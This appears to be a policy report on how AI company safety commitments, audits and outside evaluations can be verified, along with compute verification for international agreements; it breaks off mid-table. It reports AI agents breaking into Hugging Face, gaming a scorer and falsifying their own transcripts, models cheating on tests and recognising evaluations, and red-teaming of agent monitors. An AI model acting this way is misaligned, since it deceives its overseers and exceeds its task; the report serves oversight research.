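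The signatories also plan to meet regularly to write standards together. That could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors on how they run their businesses. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A shared pool to pay auditors, like Gujarat's, might face the same objection unless a government set it up.

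In January anyone will be able to see which companies have announced an auditor, but unless the companies publish the audits, outsiders won't know what the auditors examined. A separate federal framework for frontier models, which emerged from a White House meeting in August 2026, is itself still private, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Outsiders therefore can't compare a company's conduct with it.

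### Companies that write their own standard

Under most of these texts, the company writes the framework against which others judge it. The law may list the subjects a framework must cover, but the company largely decides how much risk is too much. A compliance audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but a company with weak rules, such as one that promises only what it already does, will pass easily. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom saw the same problem of shallow promises in treaties.

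As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, a federally licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The very largest developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

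The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This is a sensible incentive, but it works only if someone can show that the protection was inadequate. Catastrophes are rare, and there is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of one against a model's benefits, so a lax verifier might keep its licence for years.

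The bill may change a good deal before Congress votes on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, and that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on third-party audits, which might have put Illinois's law in doubt. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rewritten version would leave stricter state laws in force.

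A company can also change its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. The new version does provide for regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

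Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, and states reason the same way when they refuse to disarm alone. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the danger of pausing alone when it made the promise. The old commitment was also most valuable in the situation that the new version exempts, a close race in which stopping puts a company at a serious disadvantage.

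An auditor could have found Anthropic in full compliance with its policy both just before and just after the rewrite, even though the promise had become much weaker. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described such changes as a "moving goalpost". The institute's index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

A developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, whereas a state usually can't rewrite a treaty without the other parties, though it can leave one, as North Korea did. Illinois will require developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. Such a rule would have changed little in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic published both its new policy and its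 reasons. Requiring notice before a change takes effect, and judging each model by the framework in force when its training began, would be more useful. However, a company that can't easily retreat from a promise may promise less to begin with.

### Scoring companies from public documents

The most careful test of whether companies kept their pledges covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. These include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using what it had published by the end of 2024.

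The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

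A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, and the company may still have done what it promised. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, because the details could help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

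Even the wording of the pledges was hard to interpret. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 76 per cent of them. If each had awarded points at random at the average rate, they would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on a score. Some of the promises, such as "protecting children", could be read in many ways. Meta got that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

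The scope of the pledges was unclear too. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Two months later, for eight more companies, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Wang and colleagues reasonably scored each company on its flagship model, but a company could argue that the pledge never covered it.

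The choice of indicators has a large effect on the scores. The four indicators on watermarking (marking images or sound as made by AI) produced the highest average, 92 per cent, but half of the companies got full marks on them because they made no models that generate images or sound. The data-analysis company Palantir was one of them. It earned 11 of the 30 points, four of them for watermarking, and without those indicators its score would fall from 37 to 27 per cent. The average for all 16 companies would fall from 53 to 47 per cent. If Wang and colleagues had left out model security instead, the average would have risen to 57 per cent.

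The number of indicators for each commitment also affects the score. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights, so a company that met every other indicator but did nothing to secure its weights would still score 90 per cent.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. Membership itself helped to earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that point adds only 3 percentage points, which explains little of the gap. The members are also among the richest developers, with the most staff to write reports, and some of the commitments suit them better than they suit companies that mainly build products on other companies' models. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the association made its members behave better.

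The *AI Safety Index* is more recent and broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

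The two scorecards rank the companies they share in a similar order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places at the top, but the scores themselves are very different. OpenAI met 83 per cent of the White House indicators and got a C from the Future of Life Institute, mainly because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had taken the steps it had promised, giving credit for modest ones, while the institute's experts judged whether its safety practices were good enough for the dangers they foresee.

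Some of the institute's indicators have little to do with promises. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute's own campaign. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered are the five with the highest grades. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer, or perhaps the answers gave the experts more to reward. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much any indicator mattered.

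This also makes changes over time hard to interpret. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it stopped answering the survey, but for that edition the institute had also added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and a new expert had joined the panel. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which would justify a low grade by itself, but the fall could have several causes.

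The two projects treat missing information about security differently. Wang and colleagues gave no points for security practices that a company had not described, so not disclosing them lowered its score. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on the security of model weights because companies so rarely disclose it, and looked instead at how they assess cyber risks from their models. Not disclosing that spending therefore had no direct effect on a company's score.

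Both projects rely heavily on what companies choose to say. The institute also uses news reports and outside tests of models, but it acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". That assumption is a serious weakness in judging conduct. Starting in July 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, some of which dated back to April. The experts who gave Anthropic the top grade in June could not have known this from public documents, and Anthropic itself may not have known yet.

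### Claims of broken promises

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, looks for specific promises that companies have broken. Promises with dates are the easiest to check. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed, which anyone could establish without access to the company. xAI published the framework in August.

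In February 2026 the Midas Project made a more serious claim. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers. OpenAI's framework seemed to require these safeguards for models with a "High" risk for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as one.

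OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

The two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what its framework meant. Russia and the United States had a similar dispute over converted launchers under New START. The Midas Project's reading fits the published wording better, since a reader could not have guessed the extra condition. But OpenAI wrote the framework, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking it. An independent body that could rule on a framework's meaning before a release would have been useful.

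The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a fairly specific framework and a report on how it had applied it, so the group could compare the two. Companies that disclose the most will therefore tend to face the most claims of this kind, and a company that has faced none may have published less or used vaguer terms.

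## Reports from outside evaluators with access to AI companies

A watchdog group can only work from what a company has published. AI companies have let a few outside evaluators see much more, from unreleased models to the raw records of a serious security incident. These evaluators' reports are the best independent evidence of what happens inside the companies. But the companies chose what the evaluators could see, and often had a say in which findings they could publish.

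### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public product, and most evaluators have no more than this, according to Brundage and colleagues. Anyone with an account can question a model, study its answers and publish the results without asking the company's permission. But if a model refuses to help write malicious software, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter stopped it.

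Evaluators with early access test a model before its release, when the company can still fix the problems they find. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems this way, and the developers dealt with them before release. But evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Developers have also changed models during testing, which invalidated the earlier results.

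Some developers also give testers a version of the model that has no safeguards and answers requests the public version would refuse. Testers use it to estimate the worst that could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards, or stole the model and removed them. They may also be able to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can show that a correct answer came from cheating.

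Evaluators can learn things from internal documents and interviews with staff that they couldn't learn from any test of a model. Records of how the company used its computing power, for example, might reveal a model it hadn't disclosed. Staff can also say whether a safety check that exists on paper has ever delayed a release.

Evaluators continuously present inside the company could watch it make decisions and would notice if it changed a model the week after they tested it.

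Researchers call access to a model "black-box" if testers see only its answers, "grey-box" if they see part of its workings, and "white-box" if they can examine everything, including the weights. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, seen a model's training data or internal workings.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four levels of assurance. The costs are their own loose estimates.

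| Assurance | Time | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could conclude | What the audit would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's written assurances | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
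| Moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
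| Very high | Continuous | Everything, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computer chips | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The step from moderate to high assurance matters most for completeness. At moderate assurance, auditors assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At high assurance, they would account for all of the company's computing power, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium.

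Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work a month and its records account for 92. The other 8 could be idle time, failed jobs or a secret training run. If training a dangerous model takes 5 units, the records can't rule out that the company trained one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for computing power is technically difficult, which is probably one reason high assurance isn't feasible yet.

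An auditor's findings can also all be correct and still give a wrong picture of the company, because the audit didn't cover everything that matters. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still do dangerous work when other software lets it use tools over many steps. A company may also protect its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly secured internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

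Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier developers, and moderate assurance soon for the most advanced. They expected moderate assurance to become feasible by mid-2026, high assurance possibly in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments starting soon.

Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from growing demand for audits, which is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. It is less of a reason to doubt their list of what each level would miss, since a seller of audits would usually prefer to leave that out.

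### Reviews and tests before the summer of 2026

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much of the published work with inside access. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would carry out sabotage. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, safeguards and information on how people used the models. It broadly agreed that the risk was very low, but had doubts about parts of the argument. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first limited-assurance audits.

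METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. A reviewer who starts from the company's own argument may also miss a risk that the company left out. The experts who score countries' health systems have a similar problem, because they start from the government's own assessment.

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk reports in March and May 2026 and published reviews of two sections of a third in October and November. Three of these four reviews covered only one section of a report, so they provide no assurance about the rest of it.

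Evaluators learn more by attacking a safeguard than by reading about it. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how an outside tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the AI agents working for its staff. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. METR published the results in March 2026. Such a test resembles planting falsified items in a nuclear store, because the testers know what the monitoring should have caught.

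The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In September 2026 it reported testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs in a fully simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The rate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

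Outsiders couldn't have run this test on the public product because its filters would have interfered. Those filters also make 29.2 per cent a poor estimate of how often the public version would behave this way. The comparison between the two models is more useful than either figure alone, and it suggests that the newer one needs stronger controls.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

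OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible exercises searched widely for ways to cheat. Many noted in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back, and none tried to alert a human.

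The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's first account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

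The evidence for this conclusion is moderately good. An AI tool read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. But nearly all 100 showed some interest in the scorer, and 89 showed some interest in solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. The results suggest that OpenAI's first account was incomplete rather than wrong.

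Wijk and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI had given them complete records. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did, and then about 200 more. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators drew 100 random messages from their copy of the agents' main message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents that had written only three of those fifteen.

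OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. They drew another 100 messages and found the likely authors of 99. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be as low as 95 per cent. The check covered only the main message board, although the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

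With the fuller records, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of their own transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding the missing transcripts. Its own investigation was still under way, and it invited the evaluators back twice to fill the gaps. But a report based on the first selection could have described each of those transcripts accurately and still missed most of what happened. The investigators discovered the gap only because they could compare the transcripts with a second source, the message board.

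OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their remit did not include confirming its claims.

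The investigators' main analysis tool was another weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Inspectors have much the same problem when they rely on interpreters employed by the state they are inspecting.

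### Promises of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators within it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

The published results so far look much like earlier work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This was a valuable result, but Anthropic had hosted a similar three-week test months before the promises, and neither test gave evaluators a continuous presence at the company.

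Whether the promises add anything will depend on terms that the words "embedded" and "evaluator" don't specify. A company could give evaluators a desk but keep them out of the meetings where it decides on releases. It could also end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the staff, as factory auditors can with long-term clients.

### How independent the evaluators are

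METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess whole companies instead of single models and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. This would bring METR closer to an auditor's role, but METR has no legal right to inspect companies and depends on them to invite it.

OpenAI did not pay METR for the Hugging Face investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000, which is as much as an entire limited-assurance audit might cost. A poorer evaluator could not have done the work without this help, and the company can decide not to offer it next time.

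Evaluators' need to be invited back may affect their reports even when they are not paid. Wijk and colleagues, to their credit, say they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A ban on payment would therefore not make evaluators fully independent, because METR depends on AI companies for access, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on plants for fees.

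OpenAI also had a good deal of control over what the Hugging Face report could include. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a sensible safeguard, because readers at least learn whether the investigators thought the cuts mattered.

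The terms for ordinary model tests are similar. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR understood that the review would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same approval requirement for an evaluation of another OpenAI model in November 2025.

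On the online forum LessWrong, some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. One called for investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. A legal right of access would fix the problem that worried Wijk and colleagues, because a company couldn't respond to a harsh report by keeping investigators out.

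Few other people could do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may skip some models because of its limited capacity. The shortage gives METR some bargaining power, since a company that fell out with it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. But the shortage also makes second opinions rare, and the new audit laws will increase demand for evaluators.

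Brundage and colleagues suggest several other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. Insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments because they pay if something goes wrong, although some do not cover harm from AI at all. The paper recommends none of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

### What a test result can prove

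METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to get from a test to a claim about compliance. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

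GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same way, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task had ruled out. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
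| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because they treat cheating differently. Suppose that a model tries a 16-hour task ten times. It cheats in six runs, and in the other four it succeeds twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent, based on only four runs, if the cheating runs are excluded. The curve might therefore cross the halfway mark well below 16 hours in the first case, well above it in the second, and almost anywhere in the third.

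Also, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the model can do honest work. It may understate the danger, though, because a model that breaks rules could achieve more than its honest results suggest. But finding a loophole in a test doesn't show that a model can complete a 270-hour project. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

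METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test was inconclusive, and part of the evidence it used instead was reported by OpenAI itself.

Even a perfect measurement of a time horizon would have settled only one part of a compliance claim. An auditor would also have to find out, by other means, whether the company had put the required safeguards in place, whether they worked, and whether the version on sale was the one that evaluators had tested.

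Tests are also much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that writes a working cyberattack during a test clearly has the ability, but if it fails, a more skilful tester with more time might have got it to succeed. An outside evaluator can therefore often refute a company's claim that its model is below a threshold, but can seldom prove the claim.

### Models that recognise tests

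*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured evaluation awareness by asking models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Those models are more than a year old. METR saw substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment.

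A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect the results. If evaluators see no misbehaviour in 300 runs, they can normally be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. But if the model recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, the same result is consistent with misbehaviour in up to 5 per cent of ordinary use. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, so evaluators can't simply correct for it.

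A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and the Hugging Face agents behaved badly even though they knew they were doing a scored exercise. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore still informative, though good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model recognises the test.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and would probably have noticed worse. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

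The reasoning is sound, but it means that no test result a developer could offer would reassure an evaluator. A safe model and a model that hides its misbehaviour well could produce the same results. Telling them apart requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in tests. METR says getting this evidence requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a normal evaluation before release doesn't provide. Attacking the monitoring systems, as testers did at Anthropic and OpenAI, is one way to get some of this evidence.

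### Are imperfect tests better than none?

METR calls its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol an excellent step forward, and supports trying out such arrangements before making them formal. It has a good case, because outside evaluators found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and showed that the first Hugging Face records were badly incomplete. These findings are useful even if the evaluators missed many other problems. After the break-in, METR also urged companies to log all such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. With a full log, outsiders could choose which incidents to examine instead of relying on the company's choice.

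The main argument against weak outside tests is that people may trust them too much. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A company could cite a friendly three-week review as a state with a hidden warehouse cites a clean inspection of its depot. Lawmakers might then see less need for a legal right of access.

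This danger is mainly a reason to be careful about how people use the results. A regulator could treat a failed outside test as strong evidence and a pass as weak evidence. It could accept a pass as proof of compliance only if the evaluator had chosen what to examine and could publish without the company's approval. Under that rule, even a short test with limited access could do some good. A company that wanted more credit for passing would have to give evaluators more freedom.

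## Feasibility studies for verifying AI agreements between states

No treaty gives inspectors the right to check how a country uses its AI chips, so there are no inspection records. The evidence consists of engineering analyses and a few laboratory prototypes, which can help show whether inspectors could check an agreement if states wanted one.

Most proposals concentrate on computing power, because chips are physical objects that people can count, whereas data and algorithms fit on a few small drives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for work that requires thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm four things.

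| What inspectors have to confirm | Example of a violation | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| The state did the work it declared | It reports training a translation model but trained something else | Correctness |
| The declared work follows the rules | It openly declares a model that never had a required safety test | Compliance with the rules |
| Known data centres did no undeclared work | A secret training run uses spare time on declared chips | Completeness |
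| No data centres are hidden | Smuggled chips run in an unlisted building | Completeness |

Good checks on three of these claims won't deter a state that can break the fourth without getting caught. A state could also combine a little secret work at known sites with a few hidden chips, so each check has to detect violations smaller than the total that would matter.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each could cover all four claims by itself.

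AI chips could generate records of their own work. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could sign a certificate recording the code and data that produced a model. Another feature, confidential computing, would let inspectors run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model itself. Some chips could stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. No other layer would reveal as much about what a chip did, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the inspected state controls and may have made. Such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

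Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so analysts can check whether the data matches the declared work. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres. Analysts couldn't read encrypted data unless the state shared its keys. Taps between racks of servers would also miss data sent between chips in the same rack, and tapping every chip would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced networking equipment.

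Sensors outside the chips could record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and inspectors would compare the readings with what the declared work should have produced. Inspectors would also rerun random parts of that work on chips they trust and check that the results roughly match. Because sensors are imprecise, a small secret job could go undetected within the margin of error. A state might also invent a training record that passes these partial reruns.

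Whistleblowers could expose any of the four kinds of violation without new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. However, a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. This will become easier as AI systems do more of the research.

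Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their answers. Limiting the interviews to an agreed list of topics would protect unrelated secrets. Well-rehearsed staff could lie successfully, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could easily abuse them.

Intelligence agencies could check compliance without the other state's cooperation, using informants, intercepted messages, hacking and satellites. These are the main methods that could still work if the state stopped admitting inspectors. But a state could put a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking factory, and other governments would find it hard to check one agency's claims.

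Six layers of verification are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each has a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 95 per cent (1 − 0.6⁶). But if secrecy among a few trusted people defeats whistleblowers, interviews and spies alike, those three act as one layer, and the chance falls to 87 per cent (1 − 0.6⁴). If states can also get around the three technical layers, it falls to 40 per cent. This last case is the closest to the present, because Baker and colleagues expect that states could do so until research has made substantial progress.

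### Checking one declared training run

This example uses invented numbers to show how inspectors could combine simple measurements. Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 100 units of computing (one unit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations). A state declares a run of 60 units, which took 20,000 chips about 116 days, or 10⁷ seconds. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Inspectors first multiply the number of chips (N), their top speed (r) and the running time (t):

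$$N \times r \times t = 20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 10^{7} = 2 \times 10^{26}$$

The run could have used up to 200 units, twice the limit, so the inspectors need more evidence. If the site had only 10,000 chips, the maximum would be 100 units and they wouldn't need any more evidence.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and their power use shows roughly how hard they worked. Suppose a chip draws 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at full speed, with power rising in proportion to the work. The meters show an average of 340 watts, so the chips worked at about 40 per cent of their top speed:

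$$\frac{340-100}{700-100} = 0.40$$

The total is 80 units. If the meters could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 17 watts, the true figure lies between 74 and 86 units. The run was therefore within the limit, but it seems to have used 14 to 26 units more than the state declared.

The extra power might be innocent, because moving data also takes energy. The inspectors repeat random parts of the declared work on their own chips and find that it draws 325 watts. That leaves 15 watts per chip unexplained, or 32 watts if the site's meters read 17 watts too low. In the worst case, the state could have done about 11 units of secret work (32/600 × 200).

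These bounds depend on details that a state could exploit. A chip does more operations per watt at lower numerical precision, so inspectors have to know which precision the state used. A state could also split one model's training into two declared runs of 60 units each. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover all of a model's training, and inspectors would have to check whether each run started from an existing model.

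The meters also don't measure the use of chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. In the example, three hidden sites of that size, used as heavily for the same 116 days, would do another 60 units. If they trained the same model as the declared site, the total would exceed the limit, but the declared site would still pass its inspection.

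### How soon could inspectors start?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which agreements inspectors could check under unfavourable conditions. They assume that states can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work.

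| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
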